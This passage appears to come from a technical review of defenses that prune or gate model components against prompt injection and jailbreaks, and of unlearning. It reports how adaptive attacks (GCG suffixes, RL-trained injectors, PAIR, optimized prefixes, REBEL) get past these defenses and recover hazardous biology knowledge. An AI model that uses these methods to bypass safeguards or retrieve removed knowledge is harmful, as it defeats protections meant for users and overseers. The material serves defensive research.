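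The method can miss backup neurons, just as gradients can miss redundant inputs to an OR gate. It scores each neuron in the intact model and selects all the neurons to remove at once, so a backup that is inactive on the eight sample prompts gets a low score and stays in the model.

### A search for attacks on CachePrune

Wang and colleagues optimized an attack against their own mask. They used a version of GCG to find ten tokens to place before the planted instructions in SQuAD. They chose the tokens to try to increase the model's bias toward the injection, which is the same measure the defense uses to select neurons.

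On Llama-3-8B without a defense, the ten tokens raised the success rate from 28% to 98%. With the mask in place, the search raised it only from 7.4% to 7.7%. This is the best evidence for CachePrune, since the same search was very effective on the unprotected model.

The results on the other two models are much weaker evidence. The search raised the success rate on undefended Mistral-7B only from 9% to 12% and had almost no effect on undefended Phi-3.5-mini. The low rates on the pruned versions could therefore be due to a weak attack rather than to the pruning. On Phi, the researchers also tried 30 tokens instead of ten and five times as many rounds, with similar results. They acknowledge that the search may have got stuck and that a better algorithm might succeed more often.

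Even on Llama, the attack was modest. It searched for a single string to use on every prompt, with 20 rounds of optimization over 24 examples. Wang and colleagues did not try a separate search for each target, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, or human attackers. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of cache reuse, found CachePrune ineffective, but its attacker worked through a cache shared between users rather than by planting text in a document.

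### A gate for every head

Heads of Security removes no neurons. It applies each gate by adding a learned number to the head's attention scores, and the trust labels of the two tokens involved determine which number. The attention weights become

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + \log \sigma(g)\right)$$

where *g* is the learned number and the function *σ* turns it into the gate. Adding the gate's logarithm inside the softmax multiplies the token's weight by the gate.

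Suppose a head gives a trusted token a score of 2 and an untrusted token a score of 3. Softmax raises *e* to each score, which gives 7.4 and 20.1, so the untrusted token gets 73% of the attention. A gate of 0.1 adds −2.3 to the untrusted token's score, lowering it to 0.7. Raising *e* to that score gives 2.0, so the token's share falls to 21%.

The attacker's text cannot change the gate, but it can change the score. If different wording raised the untrusted token's score from 3 to 5.3, that token would again get 73% of the attention. An attacker may therefore be able to overcome the gate, unless the gate is so close to zero that no text can produce a high enough score.

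Shilov and colleagues froze Llama-3.3-70B and trained only the 46,080 gate numbers. Each training example has a prompt containing an injection and two replies, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection. Training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. The main defense they compared against, SecAlign, uses the same kind of training but adjusts 349 million numbers on Llama.

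### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The first adaptive test used RL-Hammer, a black-box method that trains a language model to write injections. The attacking model, Llama-3.1-8B, receives a goal, writes text to plant in a tool's output, and gets a reward when the target model takes the attacker's action. Shilov and colleagues trained several attackers on 310 goals from InjecAgent, a collection of tasks for models that use tools, then tested them on 100 other goals. An attack counted as successful if the target's first action was to call the attacker's tool.

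The table shows the highest success rate any attacker reached. GPT-OSS-20B is an OpenAI model that can do more or less reasoning before answering.

| Target model | No defense | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 100% | 82% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

InjecAgent's fixed injections never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort, with or without a defense, so a test using only those injections would have shown no difference between the three versions.

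The gates did much better than SecAlign, but the attackers that reached 10% and 1% had trained against SecAlign rather than the gates. The attacker that trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort succeeded on only 3% of its training attempts, and the one that trained against the gated Llama never succeeded, so they had little or no reward to learn from. At low effort, the attacker that trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 40% of its training attempts and went on to reach the 36% in the table.

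These low rates could therefore mean that working injections are rare, or only that the first one is hard to find with this kind of training. Either way, the defense offers real protection against an attacker with only black-box access and a similar budget, but the low rates don't show that the model has lost the ability to follow injected instructions.

### A white-box attack still gets through

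A second test gave the attacker the weights, the gates and the gradients. Shilov and colleagues started from Claudini, a system in which an AI model improves attack algorithms by editing their code and testing the results. They had GPT-5.6 Sol produce 50 versions of an attack algorithm aimed at the gated GPT-OSS-20B. They chose one that worked on three of six practice cases, then ran it on 200 new targets. For each target, the algorithm searched for a 120-token suffix to add to the injection.

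The attack reached a 50% success rate against all three versions of the model, but the gates made it more expensive. The figures are the number of arithmetic operations per target:

| Benchmark | No defense or SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | about 2.2 × 10^16 | about 6 × 10^16 |
| InjecAgent | about 0.9 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 |

Attacking the gated model took roughly three times as much computation as attacking the undefended one. This would matter to someone attacking thousands of targets on a fixed budget, but much less to someone attacking only one. At the full budget of 10^17 operations, the attack succeeded on 95% of InjecAgent targets on the undefended model and 90% on the gated one.

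Adapting the attack made a large difference. Before the 50 rounds, Claudini with the same budget broke only 2% of the InjecAgent targets on the gated model and 31% on the undefended one. A tester who used only that earlier version would have concluded that the gates blocked nearly every attack.

Attacking Llama-3.3-70B takes far more compute, so the researchers raised the budget fiftyfold and tested only 20 AgentDojo targets. The attack succeeded on 12 targets with no defense, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates. Both defenses seem to help, but 20 targets are too few to rank them. The seven successes also show that some suffixes defeat the gated Llama, although RL-Hammer had found almost no working injections on InjecAgent.

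The success rates don't show how these suffixes worked. They may have raised the scores of injected tokens enough to overcome partly closed gates. They may also have relied on heads that still attend freely to untrusted text, as some must for the model to perform its task. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to close particular gates completely while the model processes a successful attack.

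### Heads that attend more to untrusted text

Most of the gates shift attention from untrusted to trusted text, but a minority shift it the other way. Shilov and colleagues suspected that the heads in this minority help the model notice injections. They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B with an email task in which the model must summarize messages and report any planted instructions. They switched on only the gates that shift attention away from untrusted text, then only those that shift attention toward it.

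| Gates in use | Followed the injection | Reported the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.0% |
| Only those that shift attention away | 0.31% | 3.6% |
| Only those that shift attention toward | 0.32% | 28.2% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.1% |

The second group helped with detection when used alone, but in the complete defense the first group's effect outweighed it, and the model reported far fewer injections than it had with no gates. A user of the gated model would be less likely to follow up on an attack, because the model would usually ignore the planted text without mentioning it.

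Each group of gates on its own lowered the rate of following injected instructions about as much as both groups did together, so their effects seem to overlap. However, all of these rates are below 1%, and the differences between them may come from a few emails.

The gates also changed how the model represents who is speaking. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the speaker from the model's internal values. With the gates, the classifiers rated tool outputs as more likely to be tool outputs, and injected instructions as less likely to be the user's words. This fits the idea that injections work when a model mistakes them for the user's request, but it doesn't prove that the change in representation made the model resist them.

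### What the gates cost

On ordinary exams, where every part of the prompt is trusted, the gates barely lower accuracy. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 56% on the difficult exam MMLU-Pro without a defense and 55% with the gates. With SecAlign it scored 16%, often because it answered one of the examples instead of the question. Part of the gates' advantage is built in, because softmax rescaling cancels any factor applied to all the attention weights, and in an all-trusted prompt every token has the same label except the chat-format tokens.

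Tests that contain untrusted text are more revealing. In three-turn conversations with one piece of untrusted data, the gated Llama completed nearly every instruction, while SecAlign's completion rate dropped to 43% on one turn. On AgentDojo, the gates raised the share of harmless tasks that Llama completed from 54% to 59% and cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 23% to 1%.

AgentDyn, which uses the same kind of test for shopping, work on GitHub and everyday errands, gave a different result. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time with the gates and 5.4% with SecAlign, but Llama completed only 18% of the harmless tasks with the gates, compared with 42% with SecAlign and 34% without a defense.

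Shilov and colleagues trained gates of different strictness for GPT-OSS-20B. Without a defense, the model completed 58% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks. The mildest gates lowered this to 55% and the strictest to 42%. The headline results for this model come from the strictest gates, so its low attack success rates come with the drop to 42%.

Some loss is probably unavoidable when a task depends on instructions in outside material. The researchers' example is installing a software package, where the user may want the model to follow steps on a web page. A label that treats the whole page as untrusted can't separate those steps from an attacker's instructions.

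### Does the trust label explain the difference?

The gates might be harder to attack than CachePrune, in part because they use trust labels that the application assigns and the attacker's wording can't change. CachePrune learns its mask from sample attacks, so the mask reflects the neurons those attacks used, and a new attack might use others.

This explanation is incomplete. CachePrune also has a trust label, since it needs to know where the untrusted document begins and ends. SecAlign receives untrusted text in a separate, marked part of the prompt, yet RL-Hammer succeeded against it more than 80% of the time. The gates are also learned from sample attacks, using about 16,000 pairs of replies for GPT-OSS-20B, while CachePrune uses eight prompts.

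In a control experiment, Shilov and colleagues replaced the learned gates with one fixed gate for untrusted text, the same for every head and layer. This version uses the label but learns nothing from attacks, so it shows what the label can do by itself. The table compares it with learned gates of three strengths on GPT-OSS-20B. "Tasks" is the share of the user's tasks that the model completed while under attack, and "attacks" is the success rate of fixed injections.

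| Gates | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| Uniform, factor 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| Uniform, factor 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| Uniform, factor 0.04 | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |
| Learned, mild | 64.6% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.9% |
| Learned, medium | 61.8% | 1.7% | 45.9% | 3.9% |
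| Learned, strict | 59.6% | 1.1% | 38.8% | 0.9% |

The label alone could stop nearly all the fixed injections, but only by making the model nearly useless. Learned gates gave similar security and kept much more of the model's ability. At an attack success rate of 4% to 5% on AgentDyn, for example, the model completed 46% of tasks with learned gates and 32% with the uniform gate. So the label determines which text the defense can suppress, and training finds the attention heads where suppression does the least harm.

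The control used only fixed attacks, so it can't show whether the label or the learned pattern was responsible for the resistance to RL-Hammer. Testing that would require training new attackers against the uniform gate. No published experiment appears to run the same search against both CachePrune and the gates. The existing tests used different models, tasks and attacks, so CachePrune's 7.7% and the gates' 10% are not comparable.

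Trust labels also protect against injected text only if that text is labeled correctly. In a test with web pages, Shilov and colleagues treated fixed parts of the page, such as buttons, as trusted and anything that users could write as untrusted. If an attacker placed text in a trusted part, the gates would not suppress it.

### Text that the model must preserve

Suppressing an injected instruction can be a mistake even when the model should not follow it. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a letter that contains the sentence "Send money to this account." The model should not send money, but it should translate the sentence. If it leaves the sentence out, the translation is wrong, and the user loses a sign that the letter is a fraud. *SecFid* (2026) is about this problem in tasks such as translation.

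The problem is clearest for a defense that deletes the injected text. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents one such defense, Rennervate, which uses attention patterns to estimate whether each token belongs to an injection. It averages the estimates over neighboring tokens and deletes those it flags. The model then works from the cleaned text, which is useful when the user wants an answer from the rest of the document. In the translation example, the model could not translate the suspicious sentence because Rennervate would have deleted it.

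Gates leave the text in place, so a gated model could in principle translate the sentence without obeying it. The translation might be inaccurate, however, because the gates reduce attention to all untrusted text without distinguishing commands from the words around them. The fall in reported injections from 11% to 3% suggests that the gated model sometimes uses planted text less even when the user has asked about it.

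The usual measures of usefulness would mostly miss this kind of error. CachePrune's tests compare the reply with a short answer that doesn't depend on the planted text. Shilov and colleagues counted an email summary as successful if it covered the theme of every relevant email, so a summary could leave out a sentence and still pass. Even by this measure, the strictest gates on GPT-OSS-20B lowered the success rate from 96% to 89%. A translation test would have to check separately that the planted sentence appears in the output and that the model did not act on it.

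## Does suppressing heads or attention paths stop jailbreaks?

Trust labels like those in Heads of Security don't help against a jailbreak, so a defense has to use sample attacks or the model's activity on the prompt to decide what to suppress. Researchers have tried weakening individual attention paths, scaling chosen heads, and pruning small weights throughout the attention layers.

### How an optimized suffix reaches the reply

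Chat software wraps the user's message in a template, which adds a few formatting tokens after the message to mark where the reply begins. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examines how GCG suffixes affect these tokens. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply agreeably. The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma-2-2B and blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the template tokens, but only some failed when they blocked the opening words of the reply.

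To check whether the suffix only supplies those opening words, the researchers forced the reply to begin with agreement and repeated the test. For most suffixes, blocking the path to the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of the attacks. They also copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack with the same request. In most of the 300 pairs, the model then gave the harmful reply.

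The attention part of a layer can be split into separate contributions. What token *i* adds to token *j* through head *h* of layer *l* is

$$Y_{i \to j}^{(l,h)} = A_{j,i}^{(l,h)}\, x_i\, W^{(l,h)}$$

where *A* is the attention weight, *x* is the earlier token's vector, and *W* is the head's matrix for turning that vector into output. Adding up the contributions from all tokens and heads gives the layer's attention output at token *j*, apart from some normalization.

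At the last template token, the researchers measured how much of this output came from the suffix. In the upper half of the layers, successful GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, the suffix supplied nearly all of the output and the harmful request almost none. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to contribute more, with a correlation of 0.55 in layer 20.

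### Weakening the strongest contributions

The defense built on this finding has to work without information about which tokens belong to a suffix, so it ranks all contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, in every head and layer, by attention weight. It then scales the top 1% down to a tenth of their size. It needs no training or sample attacks, and it makes a new selection for each prompt, so it doesn't silence any head permanently.

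| Model | Attack success without the defense | Attack success with it | MMLU without | MMLU with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60% | 9% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

The first column is the same for all three models because the researchers used the same mix of prompts in each test set. Of the 1,500 prompts for each model, 60% were attacks that had succeeded, 20% were attacks that had failed, and 20% were borderline. The results therefore show how many known attacks the defense stops, but they don't measure how often GCG succeeds against these models.

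GCG produced all of these suffixes before the defense existed, and the researchers did not run the search again with the scaling in place. A new search could give different results because the defense always weakens the same share of contributions. If the top 1% carry half of a suffix's total influence, scaling them to a tenth removes 45% of it. If the influence is spread evenly across all paths, the same scaling removes only 0.9%. It is unknown whether any working suffixes spread their influence this way, but a search against the defended model would tend to find them if they exist.

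### ASGuard and the heads behind one attack

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) looks for attention heads tied to a particular kind of jailbreak. Its main example is a harmful request reworded in the past tense, which models often answer even though they refuse the same request in the present tense. The researchers had a language model reword each of 100 requests 20 times. They then used gradients to trace which heads mattered when the rewording worked and which mattered when the target model refused both versions. They selected the heads that appeared only when the rewording worked.

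They tried deleting these heads, then scaling them, and finally using the scaling as an aid to further training. The attack success rates were:

| Model | No defense | Heads deleted | Heads scaled | Full ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 41% | 37% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 34% | 26% | 19% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 22% | 17% | 9% |

Deleting the selected heads is the most direct test of component removal here, and its effect was small. Deleting the same number of random heads lowered the attack's success rate by only one or two points, so the selected heads do contribute to the attack. But even on Llama, where deletion worked best, the attack kept more than two-thirds of its success rate. Park and colleagues think deletion disrupts refusal later in the model but doesn't change the earlier processing that triggers the harmful reply. Backup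 heads could also explain the result, since the gradient method scores heads in the intact model and may miss those that take over only after deletion.

Scaling gives each selected head a fixed list of factors *s*, one for each entry of the head's output *H*:

$$H' = H \odot s$$

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Training adjusts only these factors to make the model refuse the sample attacks. Unlike deletion, scaling can weaken some of a head's output and strengthen the rest. Scaling stopped more attacks than deletion on all four models, but Gemma's MMLU score dropped from 72% to 50%.

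In the last step, the researchers train the whole model on more examples of refusal with the scaling still on, then remove the scaling, which restores all heads to full strength. This is meant to teach the model to refuse without relying on the suppressed heads. MMLU scores returned to within 0.2 points of their original values on all four models. The lowest success rates in the table therefore come from retrained models that no longer have any heads suppressed.

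The retrained models also refuse far more harmless requests. On harmless questions chosen because they look harmful, Llama's refusal rate rose from 29% to 67% and Qwen's from 13% to 71%. Part of the drop in attack success may come from this general increase in refusals.

A control experiment supports that reading. When Park and colleagues applied the whole procedure to ten random heads in Llama, attack success fell to 5%, lower than the 8% for the selected heads, but refusals of the harmless questions rose to 89%. The training could therefore stop the attack without the right heads, though choosing them limited the side effects.

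Park and colleagues also traced the past-tense attack again in the retrained Llama. Ten of the heads originally tied to the attack no longer were, and one still was. Two heads that had previously mattered whether or not the attack worked were now tied to it too. So the defender's training had moved part of the computation to different heads. The attack had not changed, because the language model that reworded the requests got no feedback from the model under attack.

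### Choosing and scaling heads together

AttentionSwitch, the defense by Obidov and colleagues, keeps its scaling in the finished model and leaves the original weights unchanged. It scales 20% of the heads, which is about 205 of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. For head *h* in layer *l* at token *t*, the factor is

$$\alpha_{lht} = \exp\!\left[\lambda \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde q_{lht} \cdot w_{lh}}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{lh}\right)\right], \qquad \lambda = \log 5$$

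where *q̃* is the head's query vector rescaled to a standard size, *d* is its length, and *w* and *b* are learned. The function tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1, so the factor always lies between one-fifth and five. If the expression inside tanh is 0, the head's output doesn't change. At 1 the factor is about 3.4, and at −1 it is about 0.29.

The system learns which heads to scale at the same time as it learns the scaling factors. Every head has a selection score. At each training step, the system adds random noise to the scores, scales the 20% of heads with the highest results, and then adjusts the scores and factors to move the model toward refusing the harmful examples and answering the harmless ones as it did before. Training uses 30 examples, half of them harmful, and takes about a minute on average.

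Obidov and colleagues tested which parts of the defense matter, averaging results over five models and nine kinds of harmful prompt. With the complete defense, the models refused 96.6% of the prompts. They refused 94.7% when ASGuard's method was used to choose the heads, and 92.3% when the defense scaled every head. The rate fell much further, to 82.9%, when fixed scaling factors replaced the ones that change with the text.

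The exact set of heads seems to matter less. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, any two runs shared about 74% of their selected heads, and the refusal rate hardly changed.

### Attacks aimed at the scaled model

The 96.6% comes from a static test with 2,115 prompts for each model. Without a defense, the models refused 71% of the same prompts. Obidov and colleagues then attacked each defended model directly with GCG and with PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reading the target's replies. The table shows the share of 235 harmful requests that each model refused, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

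| Model | GCG: no defense | GCG: ASGuard | GCG: AttentionSwitch | PAIR: no defense | PAIR: ASGuard | PAIR: AttentionSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 91% | 98% | 71% | 69% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 58% | 60% | 71% | 38% | 39% | 72% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 35% | 63% | 88% | 30% | 51% | 75% |
| Vicuna-13B | 72% | 74% | 90% | 47% | 46% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91% | 94% | 97% | 58% | 70% | 89% |

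Averaged over both attacks and all five models, the refusal rate was 85.2% with AttentionSwitch, 65.7% with ASGuard and 59.2% with no defense. DDPO, a defense that adds a learned vector to the input of one layer, reached 79.5%. Scaling heads with AttentionSwitch was somewhat better, but DDPO provided much of the same protection without changing any head.

The comparison probably understates what ASGuard can do. Park and colleagues designed it to learn from examples of a known attack, but here it learned from 15 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak.

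The difference between 96.6% and 85.2% can't be attributed to the new attacks alone, because the static test covered nine kinds of prompt and its defense had also trained on some jailbreaks. Obidov and colleagues ran a closer comparison, in which AttentionSwitch trained only on plain requests and refused 94.7% of static GCG and PAIR prompts. When they ran the same two methods on the defended model, the share of attacks that got through rose from 5.3% to 14.8%.

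AttentionSwitch's effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. PAIR got past the undefended Llama on 28.5% of requests. AttentionSwitch cut this to 1.7% in the static test with the matching training examples, but when PAIR could adapt to the defended model's replies, it succeeded on 21.7%. With 235 requests, the difference between 28.5% and 21.7% could be due to chance. On Vicuna, the defense cut PAIR's success from 53% to 8% even when the attack could adapt.

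Llama and Gemma both refused 91% of the GCG attacks with no defense, so their GCG results provide little evidence about whether the defense works. Obidov and colleagues also don't state how many steps or queries either attack could use, so readers can't tell how much harder the defense made it for an attack to succeed. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters.

AttentionSwitch made the models only slightly less helpful in ordinary use. They gave helpful answers to 97.7% of harmless instructions, down from 99.1%, and refused 10.1% of harmless questions with alarming wording, up from 8.6%. General damage to the models therefore probably doesn't explain the higher refusal rates.

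### Pruning without a target

An earlier idea was that a developer might not need to find any particular heads. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, tested whether a general method for shrinking models also makes them harder to jailbreak. The method, called WANDA, removes individual weights, the numbers that connect one part of the network to another. It estimates the importance of the weight from input *j* to output *i* as

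$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \times \lVert X_j \rVert$$

where the second factor measures how large that input is over a batch of text. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 2 has an importance of 1. A weight of 0.8 on an input of size 0.5 has an importance of 0.4, so WANDA would remove it first even though the weight itself is larger. For every output, the method removes the same share of the least important weights. Nothing in the calculation refers to harmful behavior.

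Hasan and colleagues pruned the attention layers of three models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 225 harmful tasks, each placed in ten handwritten jailbreaks. Llama-2 Chat refused more often as they removed up to 20% of the weights, with an average gain of 8.5%, and its MMLU score at 20% stayed within about one point of the original. After they removed 30%, it refused less often than the original model. Vicuna also improved with moderate pruning, but Mistral, which had been the least safe before pruning, hardly changed. The researchers suggest that light pruning makes a model less distracted by the elaborate story around a harmful request.

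Hasan and colleagues also ran GCG on Llama-2 for up to 500 steps on each of ten harmful requests. It succeeded on four requests with the original model, five after pruning 10% of the weights, four after 20%, none after 30% and four after 40%. They treat the result at 30% as a significant improvement, but the attack succeeded as often at 40% as on the original model, and each level was tested on only ten requests. If pruning had no effect and all five versions shared the overall success rate of 34%, at least one would show no successes about 8% of the time.

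Removing weights this way could also weaken refusal, because WANDA keeps the weights that matter most for processing text in general, and refusal may depend on weights it removes. The decline at 30% fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Park and colleagues later deleted heads to stop a specific attack, which also gave only partial protection.

### New route or silenced refusal?

In the OR-gate example, an attacker restores a behavior by activating a component that the defender left in place. A jailbreak, by contrast, may only need to prevent refusal. A model that refuses to write an insulting limerick can still write limericks, so if an attack keeps it from refusing, the components that answer ordinary requests can produce the insulting one. Deleting the heads that one attack uses would then help only against inputs that prevent refusal through those heads.

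The study of GCG suffixes fits this account. If the suffix supplies nearly all of the attention output at the last template token, the layers that begin the reply receive little direct information about the harmful request. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' attack on HiddenDetect is weaker evidence, because their search rewarded prompts for weakening a refusal signal. It shows that prompts can suppress this signal, but not that ordinary jailbreaks work this way.

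Park and colleagues explain past-tense attacks similarly, proposing that the model still recognizes the request as harmful, but some heads detect the past tense and mark the request as a question about history, so refusal never starts. Their measurements support only part of this. Simple classifiers could tell past from present tense using a single head's output, with up to 77% accuracy. This shows the heads carry information about tense, but it doesn't measure whether the model recognized the harm. Suppressing only the heads that responded most to tense worked less well than suppressing the whole selected set, so tense is probably not the full explanation.

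A more direct test would measure an internal signal of harmfulness during successful jailbreaks. If the signal stays strong while the model complies, the attack has broken the connection between detecting harm and refusing, and a defender could try to strengthen that connection. If the signal is weak, the attack has prevented the model from detecting the harm, so strengthening the connection would not help.

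### Giving refusal its own backups

Backup components make it harder for a developer to remove an unwanted behavior, but they can also help preserve refusal when an attack tries to disable it. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to keep refusing after losing the neurons most closely linked to refusal.

Each training step uses one harmful and one harmless request. For the harmful request, the method silences the selected neurons, a set *S*, and trains the model to refuse using what remains. For the harmless one, every neuron is active, and the training keeps the model's answer close to that of a frozen copy of the original. The method minimizes a weighted sum of the two errors:

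$$\mathcal{L} = 5\,\mathcal{L}^{S}_{\text{refuse}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$$

Training can change all the weights, and all the neurons work normally afterward. Like the last step of ASGuard, Mask2Shield uses temporary suppression to teach the model another way to refuse. But Mask2Shield silences neurons that help the defense, while ASGuard suppresses heads that help an attack.

Ying and colleagues tested ten models on 313 harmful requests after removing neurons linked to refusal. They selected the neurons again for each trained model instead of reusing the set from training. The original models gave harmful replies to between 80 and 279 of the requests, and the trained models to between 1 and 44.

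The training worked only when it silenced the right neurons. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave 2 harmful replies after the full training, compared with 220 when the researchers trained it without silencing any neurons and 209 when they silenced random ones. Without the preservation term, the same model gave no harmful replies, but 73 of its answers to 100 school math problems contained refusal wording. The full method reduced some models' performance. For example, Gemma-7B's score on a set of school math problems fell from 33% to 26%.

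These results show that developers can deliberately train redundancy into a behavior, but Ying and colleagues didn't test jailbreak prompts. Removing neurons disables a fixed set and leaves the others working as usual, while a prompt can affect every component that processes it, including the new backups. If a suffix crowds out information about the harmful request before it reaches any of these components, having more of them to trigger a refusal may not help.

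## Can chosen prompts bring back knowledge after removal?

Some jailbreaks work by preventing a refusal, so the model answers using knowledge it already had. Removing that knowledge should be a stronger defense, because the model then can't provide the answer even if it doesn't refuse. How strong the defense is in practice depends on whether the method removes the knowledge or only makes it harder to reach.

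### Selective pruning

The most direct method is selective pruning, which Pochinkov and Schoots describe in *Dissecting Language Models*. The defender supplies a forget set, which is text that shows the unwanted skill, and a retain set of text that the model should still handle well. The importance of a neuron *n* to a set *D* is the average size of its activation *z*:

$$I(D,n)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z(d)|$$

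The researchers chose this measure because most neurons stay near zero on most inputs, so a large value suggests that the neuron is passing on information. The neuron's score compares the two sets:

$$\text{score}(n)=\frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}$$

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron averages 0.6 on computer code and 0.2 on general text, while another averages 2 on both. Their scores are 3 and 1, so the method deletes the first neuron before the second, even though the second is more active on code. The method rescores the remaining neurons after each round of deletions.

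Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove coding ability from language models. In the largest OPT model, a removal that lowered accuracy on general text by 5% lowered accuracy on code by about 35%, so nearly two-thirds of the accuracy on code remained. A skill is harder to remove cleanly when it resembles the skills the model should keep. In an image classifier, recognizing birds separated well from recognizing other things. In the language models, Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Dangerous biology is probably more like the Python case, because it shares so much with ordinary biology.

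These tests measured how well the pruned models predicted the next token in ordinary text and code. No published study appears to have tested the pruned models against GCG suffixes, prompts rewritten by another language model, or human attackers. The scoring rule would also miss any component that, like C in the three-part OR example, stays at zero on every text in the forget set.

### Unlearning that leaves every component in place

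Most of the evidence from adversarial attacks concerns unlearning methods that fine-tune the model rather than delete parts of it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to give unwanted answers a lower probability than the original model did. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to shift its residual stream toward a fixed random vector when processing text on the forbidden topic. This obscures the information that later layers need.

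Patil and colleagues showed in 2023 that information can stay accessible in a model's intermediate layers after a fact is edited, according to *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). Reading those layers requires access to the model's internals, so the result showed that knowledge could remain but not that a prompt could retrieve it.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tried both routes on Zephyr-7B. The forget set covered hazardous biology, and they tested the model on WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 questions with four options each. They counted the most probable letter as the answer, so a refusal could not hide the model's knowledge. The original model scored 64.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. For comparison, they also trained a version to refuse such questions using DPO, a common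 method of safety training.

| Training | Plain questions | With an optimized prefix | Reading intermediate layers | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 31.8% | 54.0% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Earlier tests had found GCG ineffective against RMU. Łucki and colleagues changed the attack to search for text that, when placed before a question, would keep the model from recognizing the forbidden topic. They optimized a single prefix on six questions and used it on the whole test. Against RMU, it restored about 70% of the lost accuracy.

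The researchers assumed that the attacker had the weights of both the unlearned model and the original, which is much more access than someone who can only send text has. They searched for a prefix that moved the unlearned model's internal state closer to the original's. But once found, the prefix is ordinary text that anyone could paste into a prompt.

The last column of the table describes an attack that deletes weights. When Łucki and colleagues deleted the 0.9% of weights most responsible for RMU's effect, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 54.0%. The knowledge came back because those weights had been suppressing it. This fits the finding in *Erase or Hide?* (2025) that unlearning can create neurons that hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

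These recovery rates do not apply to a model with deleted neurons. RMU leaves the original computation of the answer intact and adds interference, so a prefix that avoids triggering the interference can let that computation work again. A deleted neuron contributes nothing on any prompt, so a prompt can restore the answer only through other components that hold the same knowledge or can derive it. This might make the attack much harder, but it could still be easy if the model stores many copies of the knowledge.

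All three models in the table scored close to chance on plain questions but far higher with the right prefix. A near-chance score on plain questions is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, whether the defender fine-tuned the model or pruned it.

### Prompts written by another model

Two studies from 2026 used attackers that can't see the weights. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had one language model write 1,500 versions of a question. They scored how much each of the target model's replies revealed, kept the 20 best prompts, and had the attacking model rewrite each one 80 times. After five rounds, the attacker could have tried 4,220 prompts on a single question. On multiple-choice questions, the attacker also received the target model's probabilities for the answer letters.

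Rybak and colleagues ran their attacks in two tests. The first used TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers train a model on biographies of 200 invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Rybak and colleagues tested 400 questions on one-billion-parameter Llama models that had unlearned 20 of the authors. The second test used 100 WMDP-Bio questions and versions of Llama-3-8B. An attack counted as a success if any of its prompts drew out the answer. The baselines were the plain question and 1,000 replies to a single unrefined attack prompt.

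| Unlearning method | TOFU: plain | TOFU: 1,000 replies | TOFU: REBEL | WMDP: plain | WMDP: 1,000 replies | WMDP: REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 5% | 19% | 36% | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 45% | 60% | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 2% | 8% | 21% | 24% | 31% |
| "I don't know" training | under 1% | 3% | 22% | 32% | 66% | 93% |

SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and GradDiff trains the model to get worse on the forget set while it improves on the retain set. NPO and SimNPO had similar scores on plain questions, so a defender could not have predicted from those scores that REBEL would succeed more often against NPO on the biology questions and more often against SimNPO on the invented authors.

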